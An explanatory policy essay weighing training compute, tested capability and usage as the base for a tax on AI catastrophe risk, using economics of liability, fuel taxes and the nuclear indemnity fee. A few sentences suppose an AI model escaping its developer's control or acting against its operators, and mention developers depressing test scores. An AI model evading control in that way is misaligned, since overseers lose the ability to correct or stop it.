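# Training compute, evaluated capability or deployment scale as the base of an AI catastrophe charge

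## What is an AI catastrophe charge, and what could it be levied on?

An AI catastrophe charge is a compulsory payment by companies that develop AI, meant to reflect the catastrophic harm that their systems may do to other people and that nobody would otherwise pay for. Such harms are so far hypothetical. Someone might use an AI system to design and release a new pathogen, or to bring down power grids and financial networks. A system might also act against its operators' intentions in a way they could no longer stop. The company pays in advance, whether or not any of this happens, much as it would pay an insurance premium, but the money goes to the state and need not buy the company any cover.

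A government has to base an AI catastrophe charge on something it can measure. The main candidates are the computation used to train a model, the dangerous abilities that testers find in it, and how much it is used.

### Why liability is not enough

The reasoning behind the charge comes from the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that prices often leave out costs to bystanders, such as those from factory smoke. Economists now call such a cost an externality. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes it as an uncompensated cost to third parties that neither market prices nor the party causing it fully absorb. A Pigouvian charge makes the factory owner pay, for each extra unit of smoke, what that unit costs the neighbours. The owner then has a reason to cut smoke until any further cut would cost more than the harm it prevents.

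Courts can do a similar job for ordinary accidents, since a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes will spend money to prevent it. This stops working once the damage exceeds what the company owns. Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" when it cannot pay the full damages it owes. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, applies the term to AI developers because their liability is limited to what they can pay, and victims bear the rest. For scale, Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States.

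Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, and its newest model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $16 trillion, as much as the pandemic. All the numbers in this example are invented except the $16 trillion. The expected harm is $16 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $500 million, because it cannot lose more than it is worth. A safety programme that costs $2 billion and halves the chance of catastrophe would prevent $8 billion of expected harm. It would save the developer only $250 million, so a developer that considers only its own finances would turn it down, even if courts were certain to hold it liable.

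The state could close the gap by charging the developer for the expected harm that liability does not cover, here $15.5 billion. If the developer adopted the safety programme, the state would recalculate the charge, which would fall by $7.75 billion. Expected liability would fall by another $250 million, so the developer would save the full $8 billion and the programme would be worth buying.

Private insurance may not be able to fill the gap, since no insurer could cover a large enough disaster either. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this an extreme judgment-proof problem, because after such an event there may be few parties left to hold to account, and in the case of human extinction even governments could not pay. Trout proposes a compulsory government indemnity with fees that follow experts' estimates of the risk, which is in effect a Pigouvian tax. Friedman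 would instead make all the leading AI companies jointly liable for whatever the responsible one cannot cover, with shares in proportion to riskiness. This scheme is not a tax, but it also needs a measure of riskiness, and Friedman suggests a formula that includes computing power, model size and revenue from AI products.

### Base and rate

Nobody can directly measure a probability of catastrophe like the 1-in-1,000 in the example, and Faivre and Cen describe the capability, probability and expected harm involved as inherently speculative. A real charge therefore needs a proxy, a quantity that the state can measure in place of the risk.

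Tax lawyers call the measured quantity the base and the money owed per unit of it the rate. The amount due is one multiplied by the other:

charge = base × rate

A tax on a data centre's electricity has kilowatt-hours as its base and a rate in dollars per kilowatt-hour. Political debate tends to focus on the rate, because it most visibly affects how much tax is paid. The base deserves at least as much attention, because it determines what a company can do to owe less.

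The state could instead charge the developer worth $500 billion for each arithmetic operation used in training, at a rate that produces the same $15.5 billion charge. The safety programme doesn't change the number of operations, so it wouldn't reduce this charge. The developer would again save only $250 million by spending $2 billion, and would again decline. Of the two charges, only the one that falls when the risk falls would lead it to buy the programme. The charge on operations would give the developer a strong reason to train with fewer of them, but whether that would make a catastrophe any less likely is a separate question.

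The United States government, for example, has long indemnified nuclear plant operators against very large accidents in return for a fee. Trout recounts that each plant's fee was its maximum power output multiplied by a fixed number. An operator could reduce the fee by building a smaller plant, a choice it made once, at the design stage, but not by training its staff better or maintaining the plant more carefully.

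Faivre and Cen list three ways a company can respond when the state puts a price on an activity: do less of it, switch to a substitute, or pass the cost on to customers, who may then buy less. Substitution needs the most attention, because it helps only if it lowers the overall harm rather than moving it somewhere the tax does not reach.

### One model, from training to use

The three candidate bases arise at different stages of a model's development and use, as the example of one language model shows.

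The developer begins with a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters or weights, which determine what the model produces from what it receives. Training consists of adjusting those numbers again and again against a huge body of text. The text reaches the model in tokens, units that are usually a word or part of a word. According to Faivre and Cen, developers trained Llama 3, a model from Meta, on 15 trillion of them. Every adjustment takes arithmetic, and the customary unit for this is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in the format that computers use for fractions. The total for the whole process is the model's training compute. The largest models take well over 10^25 operations, a one followed by 25 zeros. (FLOPS with a capital S usually means operations per second, which is the speed of a chip and not an amount of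 work.)

The developer can estimate a training run's total compute fairly well before the run starts, because it has to reserve the chips, and it knows the actual figure when the run ends. Its own logs hold the detailed record. If it rents its chips, the cloud company also knows how many ran and for how long. The total may still grow after the run, because downstream companies commonly train a model further to suit their own purposes.

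The next stage is dangerous-capability evaluation, in which testers check whether the model can do things that might contribute to a catastrophe, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding someone through making a weapon. Developers can test unfinished versions, but the results for the finished model arrive only after they have spent most of the money on training. The developer and any outside testers it has let in hold these results. The results have no natural unit comparable to the FLOP. Each test yields its own score, and somebody has to decide how many dollars to charge for a given score. The score can also change while the model stays the same, if a tester uses better tools or a cleverer set of questions.

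Running a trained model is called inference, and the operations it takes are inference compute. Deployment volume, the total amount of use, can be measured in tokens, inference compute, number of users or revenue. Whichever measure the state picks, the total starts at zero and grows for as long as the model is in service. Companies that sell access already track usage so that they can bill their largest customers, as an op-ed in The American Prospect in favour of an AI tax pointed out.

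That record exists only while the model runs on machines the seller controls. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then download and run these open-weight models without the developer's knowledge, so no single company can say how many tokens they have produced. Publication does not affect the compute figure for the original training run or the results of tests done before release.

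The order of these stages also matters for a charge meant to prevent harm. A state can demand payment on training compute before the model exists and on test results before the public can use it, but payment on use comes after people are already exposed. Faivre and Cen tie the choice of stage to whether the harm is reversible. A price on use suits the strain that AI puts on the electricity supply, which rises and falls with use. Nobody can take back a powerful model released without safeguards, so for harms like that they favour charging earlier. Catastrophic risk probably includes both kinds of harm. More users may mean more would-be attackers, but a model that escapes its developer's control can do harm even if it has no customers.

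### Taxes with other purposes

AI taxes became a subject of political debate in 2026, but most of the taxes under discussion have little to do with catastrophe. Faivre and Cen distinguish three purposes for AI taxes. Corrective taxes discourage a harmful activity by making it more expensive. Redistributive taxes move money from those who gain from AI to those who lose from it. Other taxes fund regulatory capacity, meaning inspectors, tests and audits.

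A tax's purpose affects both its base and its rate. A catastrophe charge is a corrective tax, so it needs a base as close as possible to the harmful activity and a rate near the cost of one more unit of harm. For a redistributive tax, the sensible base is wherever the gains end up, in profits or revenue, even if that base tracks no particular harm. A tax that funds regulators might reasonably use training compute as its base because large training runs create work for them, and its rate only has to cover the cost of that work.

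The best-known proposals in Congress are mostly redistributive. About three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour (Ramzanali 2026, *34 Ways to Tax AI*), so when software replaces workers, the government loses revenue just as its spending on them rises. A House bill of August 2026 would tax large AI companies at 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever brings in more. Those rates apply while unemployment is at 5% or less and go up as it rises (Osmonbekov 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). That schedule is sensible for a fund that creates jobs, but a company would owe nothing extra for a model that made it easier to build a biological weapon. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with gross receipts of at least $200 million. The tax would start a fund that pays out to every American (Reason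 2026, *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month*).

Other proposals concern data centres and the burden they place on their neighbours. Virginia has already imposed an excise on the electricity that data centres consume, the first in the country according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026). At the federal level, Senator Ron Wyden released a draft excise on data-centre revenue with the rate left blank, and Senator Ruben Gallego suggested 10%, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). Wyden's text was still a discussion draft in late November, but Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) notes that he is due to chair the Senate's tax-writing committee in 2027 and says there is a real chance of some new federal tax on data centres.

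None of these plans sets its rate by how dangerous a model is. Neither catastrophic risk nor training compute appears in the 34 headings of Ramzanali's October catalogue. Some of the same politicians do worry about catastrophe, but they address it with a ban instead of a charge. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a sponsor of the token tax, introduced what Casar's office called the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause advanced AI development until federal testing and oversight are in place.

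The term "compute tax" can mislead because it is used for two different taxes. Tax economists Gordon and Patel use it in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* for a tax on the computing power that trains models. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* uses it for a tax that the state would most likely assess in tokens, and therefore on the use of models. A catastrophe charge on training compute would reward quite different conduct from a charge on tokens.

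Gordon and Patel also explain why a base that suits one purpose may not suit another. A tax that sharply reduces an activity destroys its own revenue, so a tax that raises a lot of money has probably not reduced the activity much. They consider it a drawback of taxing training compute that the base shrinks as training becomes more efficient. This is a defect for a treasury that needs the money. For a catastrophe charge, falling revenue is a sign of success if the danger shrinks along with the number of computing operations, but not if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with fewer operations.

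A tax on exceptional profits, by contrast, barely changes behaviour, which makes it attractive for raising revenue. Faivre and Cen nonetheless suggest it for the risks of large models, including catastrophic ones, because it reaches the companies that gain most from building them. They concede that it does not price any particular harm at the margin. That seems a large concession, because the developer in the example would pay the tax and still have no good reason to buy the safety programme. They do not tie the tax to training compute or model size because they think size thresholds are brittle and companies will restructure to stay below them. This is a reasonable objection to a cutoff, but a much weaker one to a charge that rises with every operation, because a developer gains nothing special by stopping just short of a particular number of operations.

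## What makes one base better than another?

Ideally, each developer would pay exactly its expected external harm, the part of the expected harm that liability does not cover. In the earlier example this was $15.5 billion. The state would not need to tell the developer whether to train a less capable model, hire more security staff or sell to fewer customers. The developer would choose whichever removed the most danger for the money, because each dollar of expected external harm it removed would take a dollar off its bill.

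A charge on a proxy can only approximate this. Economists have studied the size of the error for decades, mostly in taxes on cars, fuel and pollution, and much of what they found applies to AI.

### The best single rate

Suppose the state charges every developer the same rate per unit of some base, although a unit is more dangerous with some developers than with others. Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, showed that the best uniform rate is an average of the harm per unit, with the most weight on the payers who respond most to the price. This usually differs from the simple average.

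Let t be the rate, and let hᵢ be the expected harm to others from one unit used by developer i. Each developer keeps adding units until the next one would be worth less to it than t. If the state raises the rate by a small amount, developer i gives up rᵢ units for each extra dollar. Each of those units was worth about t to the developer, and giving it up avoids hᵢ of harm. The payments themselves cancel out, because the state receives what the developers pay. The net gain per dollar of increase is therefore rᵢ × (hᵢ − t), added up over all developers. The state should keep raising the rate until this total reaches zero, which happens when

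t = (sum of rᵢ × hᵢ) / (sum of rᵢ)

Suppose developer A causes $2 of expected harm per unit and cuts 10 units for each dollar added to the rate, while developer B causes $10 per unit and cuts only 2. The best uniform rate is (10 × 2 + 2 × 10) / 12, or $3.33, which is below the simple average harm of $6 per unit.

The table compares these two rates with a separate ideal rate for each developer. It assumes that both developers use plenty of units at the start and that their responses stay the same as the rate rises.

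| Charge per unit | Net gain from A's response | Net gain from B's response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 for both | −$60 | $84 | $24 |
| $3.33 for both | $11 | $56 | $67 |
| $2 for A, $10 for B | $20 | $100 | $120 |

At $6, A gives up 60 units. This avoids $120 of harm, but those units were worth between $0 and $6 each to A, or $180 in total, so the charge on A causes a net loss of $60. The $3.33 rate avoids this loss but still achieves only 56% of the net benefit that separate rates would.

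If the two developers swap their responses, so that B gives up 10 units per dollar and A gives up 2, the best uniform rate rises to $8.67 and achieves 89% of the ideal gain. Each developer is as dangerous per unit as before, but the single rate works better because it now mostly changes the behaviour of B, the more dangerous one. If A did not respond at all, a rate of $10 would achieve all of the ideal gain, because B would cut back by the right amount.

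Nobody has measured how AI developers would respond to such a charge. If the developers closest to dangerous capabilities are also the best funded and the most determined to stay ahead, they will resemble B in the first version of the example. A uniform charge would then mainly discourage developers who pose little danger.

The formula also assumes that one payer's decision does not affect another's. Diamond found that the best price is lower when the people who do the most harm respond weakly to the price and strongly to congestion. *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing* (Struyven 2012), a set of MIT teaching notes, gives an example with two drivers in which the best toll is zero, even though each driver harms the other. The first driver responds to the toll and the second to traffic, so a toll that keeps the first off the road brings the second onto it. Something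 similar could happen in AI if a charge led a cautious developer to scale back and a reckless competitor took over its customers.

### What a single rate leaves undone

Petrol taxes are a good test of the theory, because a litre of petrol causes much more air pollution in some cars than in others. Knittel and Sandler (2013), in *The Welfare Impact of Indirect Pigouvian Taxation*, used about 120 million records from California's compulsory emissions inspections. The records include odometer readings, so they could work out how far each car travelled between inspections and compare this with petrol prices over the same period.

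In one study, a 10% rise in the price of petrol cut driving by about 1.5% on average. The quarter of vehicles that emitted the most nitrogen oxides drove 2.9% less, while the cleanest quarter drove very slightly more. This is the favourable case, in which the most harmful payers respond most. It made the best uniform tax about 50% higher than one based on average emissions.

Even so, the best uniform tax eliminated only about 30% of the welfare loss from these pollutants over the whole period, and about 25% in its second half. The share is still below a third in the journal version published five years later, Knittel and Sandler (2018), *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation*. Letting each county set its own tax would have raised the share by less than five percentage points. The largest improvement came from varying the tax by type of vehicle, especially by age. The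 equivalent for AI would be a risk multiplier that raises or lowers the rate for a particular developer, much as riskier American banks pay more for deposit insurance.

Knittel and Sandler also derive a formula for how much a uniform tax can achieve. It assumes that everyone responds to the tax in the same way and that harm per unit follows a lognormal distribution, in which most payers do modest harm and a few do far more. The share of the loss that the best uniform tax eliminates is then

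e^(−σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of harm per unit, a measure of how widely harm varies. If one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of three, the tax eliminates about 30% of the loss. If it corresponds to a factor of ten, the tax eliminates about half of one percent.

No data exist from which to calculate σ for AI, but it is probably large, because most models could contribute little or nothing to a catastrophe and a few might contribute a lot. If so, a flat rate on every operation or token would achieve very little, no matter how carefully the state chose the rate.

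A base can also fall short of the ideal because it records only part of what makes a product harmful. In *Sufficient Statistics for Imperfect Externality-Correcting Policies*, Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2016) found a simple way to measure the resulting loss. They fit a straight line that predicts each product's harm from the base and calculate R², the share of the variation in harm that the line explains. Taxing each product according to its true harm would be an improvement over one flat tax on every product. Under certain conditions, R² is also the share of that improvement that a tax on the base achieves.

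Jacobsen and colleagues mainly apply their analysis to fuel-economy rules. A car's lifetime emissions depend on how much fuel it burns per mile and how many miles it is driven, but the rules cover only fuel burned per mile. Using mileage records from shortly before cars were scrapped, they found that models with the same fuel rating had very different lifetime emissions. The R² was 0.29, so a policy based on the rating alone would achieve less than a third of the possible gain.

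They also examined errors in the ratings themselves. The United States had changed its laboratory test, so they could compare the old, less accurate ratings with the new ones. A policy based on the old ratings would still have achieved more than 95% of the possible gain. Random errors reduce the gain only slightly because the charge is too high for some cars and too low for others, and most of the errors are small compared with the real differences between cars.

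For an AI charge, this suggests that imprecise measurement matters less than leaving out something important. A charge on test results could tolerate a fair amount of random error in the tests. It would work much worse if the tests ignored how well developers protected their models from theft and that protection varied a lot between developers. The car result doesn't cover errors that a developer can push in its own favour, because it assumes that errors in the tax are unrelated to how payers respond.

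### Activity and care

All these calculations treat each car's emissions and each developer's danger per unit as fixed, so the tax affects only how many units people use. In practice, a developer can also make each unit safer.

*Negligence and Insufficient Activity*, a law review article, illustrates the difference between care and activity level with drivers and railways. Drivers take care when they slow down to avoid accidents, and railways take care when they fit spark catchers to protect crops. Both can also reduce harm by lowering their activity, which means driving less or running fewer trains. An AI developer takes care when it secures its servers or trains a model to refuse help with weapons, and it reduces its activity when it trains fewer models or serves fewer customers.

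Total expected harm is the amount of activity multiplied by the harm per unit of activity, and care reduces the harm per unit. A charge on activity stays the same when harm per unit falls, which is why the developer in the earlier example turned down the safety programme when the state charged for each operation.

Changing the rate cannot fix this, because at any rate the programme still costs $2 billion and does not reduce the developer's bill. The state could promise to lower the rate for everyone if the industry became safer, but one developer among many would get the lower rate whether or not it had paid for its own safety programme.

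Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf made the same point about environmental taxes in *A Tax on Output of the Polluting Industry Is Not a Tax on Pollution* (2001). A tax on electricity encourages people to use less of it but gives a power station no reason to clean its smoke.

The opposite mistake is to reward care and ignore activity. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared strict liability, under which people pay for any harm they cause, with negligence, under which they pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. Under negligence, a driver who takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so, as Shavell explains, the driver will drive more until a little more driving would bring no further benefit. From society's point of view, the driver should stop earlier, when the benefit of a little more driving equals the accident losses it adds.

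A catastrophe charge could fail in this way if it fell to zero once a model passed a safety test. The test would encourage precautions, but the developer would pay nothing for the remaining danger, no matter how many customers it served.

### The nuclear indemnity fee

The nuclear indemnity fee mentioned earlier comes from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what nuclear operators can owe after an accident and promised government money above the level of their insurance. The act's fee formula, now in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, is short:

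annual fee = $30 × thermal capacity in thousands of kilowatts

Thermal capacity is how fast a reactor can produce heat. The charge for a reactor with a capacity of 3,000 megawatts, or 3 million kilowatts, would be $90,000 a year at the full rate. It would be the same whether the reactor was in a desert or beside a city, and whatever its safety record.

The rate varied with the size of the government's promise, not with the chance of an accident. The *Fees* schedule of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, applies the $30 rate to promises worth between $400 million and $500 million and reduces it in steps to $6 for promises below $100 million. An operator with more private cover therefore paid less, which is reasonable because the government stood to lose less, but a safer operator with the same cover got no discount.

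The act uses other measures of danger for a separate class of licence, which includes research reactors. For these, the Commission must take account of a facility's type, size and location and "other factors pertaining to the hazard". For commercial power plants, where an accident could do much more damage, the act uses thermal capacity alone.

Trout is therefore right that the fee rewarded only the choice of a smaller plant. Trout's own proposal for AI could end up with a similar weakness. Trout recommends a fee for each training run that depends on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Experts would be surveyed to estimate the risk, and one sample question is how likely an AI trained on a given amount of compute is to cause a disaster. The answer would be the same for a careful developer and a careless one. To reward care, the survey would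 have to cover individual developers and their precautions.

The agency that collected the nuclear fee also regulated operators' safety, so the fee was not the only pressure on them. A crude base does less damage when other rules cover safety than when the charge is the only safeguard. The NRC reported in 2021 that private arrangements had effectively eliminated the federal indemnity for large operating reactors since 1982, so for those reactors the fee is now mostly of historical interest.

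### Thresholds and bunching

Whatever the base, the state has to decide how the charge grows with it. One option is a threshold, below which a developer owes nothing. Suppose any model trained with 100 units of compute or more incurs a charge of $50 million, and a developer wants to use 105. Cutting back to 99 would make the model slightly worse and cost the developer $10 million in profit, but it would avoid the $50 million charge, so the developer cuts back. Another developer, planning to use 200 units, would lose far more than $50 million by stopping at 99, so it pays the charge and trains the model as planned.

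If many developers face this choice, many models will fall just below 100 units and almost none just above, which economists call bunching. The models just below the line are nearly as dangerous as the ones their developers first planned, but their developers owe nothing for them. Above the line, developers have no further reason to hold back, because they owe the same $50 million for the 200-unit model as for a 1,000-unit model.

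Now suppose the state charges $500,000 for every unit, starting with the first. A model trained with 100 units still owes $50 million, but cutting from 105 units to 99 saves only $3 million, less than the $10 million the cut costs the developer. A developer might still cut back somewhat, but it would have no special reason to stop at 99. A charge that applies only to units above 100 falls between these two designs. It also causes some bunching, because a developer will stop at 100 if the next unit is worth less than $500,000 to it, but no developer can save $50 million by giving up a single unit.

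Legal duties that begin at a threshold can cause bunching just as charges can. The European Union has such a threshold, with extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Ito and Sallee found a clear case of bunching in Japan (*The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, 2018). Japanese fuel-economy targets became looser in steps as cars got heavier, and carmakers added weight to reach the next step. This made it easier to comply with a rule meant to save fuel, even though heavier cars use more fuel.

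Price-Anderson also has a threshold. After a serious nuclear accident, the act can require the operator of every reactor with at least 100 megawatts of electrical capacity to help compensate the victims, up to $95.8 million per reactor before adjustment for inflation. The operator of a 99-megawatt reactor owes nothing under this rule, so an engineer designing a reactor near the threshold has a strong reason to stay below it. However, the Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that all current commercial reactors in the United States are above the threshold. Bunching occurs only when payers would otherwise end up near the threshold, and the economics of nuclear power have presumably favoured much larger plants.

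The definition of a unit causes a related problem. If each reactor counted separately, the operator of six 120-megawatt reactors on one site could owe $574.8 million after an accident, while the operator of a single reactor of the same total capacity could owe only $95.8 million. Congress therefore allowed groups of small reactors on one site to count as one, within certain limits. An AI charge with a fixed amount per model would need a similar grouping rule, but to stop developers from avoiding the charge by dividing one large project into several models that each stay below the threshold. A charge on every operation would not need this rule, because dividing a project does not reduce the number of operations.

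### Five tests for a base

The rest of the comparison applies the same five tests to training compute, evaluated capability and deployment volume.

1. Does the base track risk at the margin? One more unit of it should mean more expected harm, by roughly the same amount for every payer. A correlation with risk overall is not enough. If the first 90% of a training run produces a harmless model and the last 10% makes it dangerous, a flat rate per operation charges far too much for the early operations and far too little for the late ones.

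2. Does it reward care? If a developer halves the danger of a model without changing its size or its number of customers, the bill should fall. The nuclear fee fails this test completely.

3. Is it known before the harm can occur? A developer that has caused a catastrophe may have nothing left to pay with. Nuclear operators can contribute after an accident because most of the country's other reactors would still be running and earning money. Even then, the act limits each reactor's contribution to $15 million a year before inflation. The AI industry has only a few leading developers, and a large enough catastrophe could ruin all of them.

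4. Can an outsider verify it? Faivre and Cen point out that electricity is easy to measure because utilities already record how much each customer uses, so the state does not have to trust the taxpayer's own figures. They also note how quickly this advantage disappears if the tax applies only to electricity used for AI. A search engine's results indirectly generate data that developers use to train models, and it is unclear whether the electricity behind those results should count.

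5. Does lowering it lower risk? This differs from the first test, because a quantity can be an excellent guide to harm as long as nobody is charged for it. The number of fire engines at a fire is a good indication of the damage, but a tax on each fire engine would lead people to call fewer of them and lose more buildings. For any AI base, the test is to find the cheapest way for a developer to reduce its bill and work out whether the world would be safer if every developer did it.

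## How well does training compute track risk, and can it be counted?

A state could charge for training compute before a model exists. This is useful only if more computing operations reliably mean more danger and the state can count them accurately enough to bill for them.

### From operations to capability

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and its loss measures how wrong the predictions are. Researchers have found that loss falls steadily as developers use more compute, provided they increase the model's size and the amount of text together. This relationship is called a scaling law. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) uses a version in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, so doubling the compute cuts loss by about 10%. Cutting it by another 10% takes a second doubling, which adds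 twice as many operations as the first.

Models with lower loss are usually better at practical tasks, though the link is uneven. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly, and on a few tasks performance fell as models got larger, then rose again at still larger sizes.

The number of operations is easy to estimate for a dense model, in which every parameter helps to process every token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

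Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so the count is

6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The 8-billion-parameter version, trained on a similar amount of text, comes to about 7 × 10^23, or one-fiftieth as many.

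The state can check such a figure against the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, training the larger Llama model would take about 190,000 chip-weeks, and more in practice because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

The Llama 3 family is also a good test of whether compute predicts ability, because Meta released eight text-only models in eight months, which left little time for its methods to improve. According to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the relation between compute and test scores in this family also predicts the improvement from OpenAI's GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which used ten times as much compute in pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text. If anything, GPT-4.5 did slightly better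 than predicted. But these conditions are favourable, because the trend comes from one developer's models over a short period. A tax would have to cover many developers who use different methods.

### From capability to risk

Heim and Koessler write that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

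Errors build up quickly along a chain like this. Suppose the correlation at each of the three links is 0.8, an invented figure and probably a generous one. If the relationships are linear and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51, which gives an R² of 0.26. By the measure that Jacobsen and colleagues applied to cars, a charge on compute would then achieve about a quarter of the possible gain.

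The link between capability and risk may be the weakest, because risk also depends on the type of model, how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools generally take about 100 times less compute to train than general-purpose models. At a flat rate per unit of compute, the developer of such a tool would pay about 1% as much, even if the tool were more useful for designing a pathogen.

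*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues against the whole approach of using compute thresholds, because better data, training methods and model designs have made compute a poor guide to what a model can do. Hooker notes, for example, that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 easily outperforms the 180-billion-parameter Falcon. Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, an AI developer, at the time, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* made much the same case to policymakers.

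Such comparisons are only partly relevant to training compute, because they count parameters rather than operations. Training a small model on a lot of text can take more compute than training a large model on little. A model with 176 billion parameters would match the small Llama model's operation count after training on only about 680 billion tokens. Hooker's general point still holds, since the best scores of small models on one public leaderboard roughly doubled in two years, from 39% to 77%.

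Hooker also objects that training compute doesn't reflect whether a developer has made a model safer by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. This objection is more damaging to a charge based on compute, because that safety work would not lower the developer's charge.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of compute thresholds. They argue that a threshold only has to identify models that deserve a closer look, and that no other measure for doing so is as cheap, available as early and as easy for outsiders to check. They also consider compute hard to manipulate. With a given set of methods, a developer that cuts compute gets a less capable model, but it might lower the model's score on a particular test without making the model much less capable.

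Both papers cite an estimate that fine-tuning a model after pre-training, giving it tools or letting it reason for longer can improve it as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Hooker takes this as evidence that thresholds miss dramatic changes in risk. Heim and Koessler think a regulator can allow for these improvements by setting the threshold about ten times lower, because they are unlikely to let a model catch up with one several generations ahead.

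Heim and Koessler have the better argument when training compute is used as a threshold. A safety margin works if the state only has to decide whether a model is above or below the threshold. It doesn't help the state decide how much each developer owes, because two developers could get the same bill even though one's model performs as if it had used many times more compute than the other's.

### A first filter and a final bill

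Heim and Koessler also warn against relying too much on compute. They would use it to choose which models regulators examine, then use tests and risk assessments to decide which safety measures a developer must take. In general, they think cruder measures of risk should have less costly and less definitive consequences.

When compute is used as a first filter, mistakes are fairly easy to correct. Under European Union law, for example, a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. A charge costs the developer more and is final unless the state refunds it. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in chip rental. For a run of that size, the $15.5 billion charge from the earlier example would be more than 200 times the rental cost. By their rule, compute alone is too crude to determine a charge this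 large.

Compute could still serve as a base for the charge. Heim and Koessler accept some precautions based on compute alone, as long as a developer can drop them once tests show they are unnecessary. The equivalent for a tax would be a provisional payment based on compute, which the state revises after testing the model. Heim and Koessler are also more willing to attach lasting duties to compute when the threshold is so high that only a few wealthy companies exceed it, and a catastrophe charge would mostly affect those companies.

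### Compute spent after pre-training

When Heim and Koessler wrote, pre-training accounted for nearly all the compute that went into a large model. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of chosen examples) usually added about 1%, and at most 14% among the large models they knew of. They therefore recommended counting only pre-training.

Developers have since put more effort into reinforcement learning, another form of training after pre-training. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming exercises, and the developer adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, so a law that counted only the operations used to adjust the parameters would leave it out.

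If the charge were based on compute used in the final training run, OpenAI would probably have owed less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the more capable model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5's final run probably used less compute, and attributes the fall to OpenAI's focus on improving the model after pre-training. Earlier GPT releases were each roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

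Before GPT-5, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds on the grounds that the leading language models were consistently those trained with the most compute. GPT-5 is an exception, but possibly a temporary one. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs for its next flagship, once it had learned to use more compute well in the later stages of training. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether this has happened, because independent estimates of training compute for the leading closed models of 2026 do not seem to be public.

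Developers and users can also get more from a model without further training by letting it write out a long chain of reasoning, or by generating many answers and keeping the best. This takes more inference compute but leaves the training count unchanged. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) concludes that this threatens the whole approach of regulating models by training compute, because a model below the threshold could perform like one above it. However, a model as weak as GPT-4 might gain little from 100,000 times the usual inference compute. The threshold could take account of inference, but whether a model crossed it would then depend partly on how people used the model.

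### What the law counts now

No current law charges developers for training compute, but several use it to decide who has extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses systemic risk. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and protect the model against theft.

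The act counts "cumulative" computation. According to a recital, which guides interpretation, this includes activities intended to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training text written by another model). This is broader than Heim and Koessler recommend, and it looks like the better choice given the growth of reinforcement learning. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties, as a rule of thumb, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

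President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, also uses the 10^26 threshold. It counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer.

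The lower threshold for models trained mostly on biological sequences shows how hard it is to choose a number. Hooker notes that one protein model exceeded this threshold about sixfold without clearly posing more risk than earlier models. A developer could also avoid it by keeping biological sequences to less than half of the training data.

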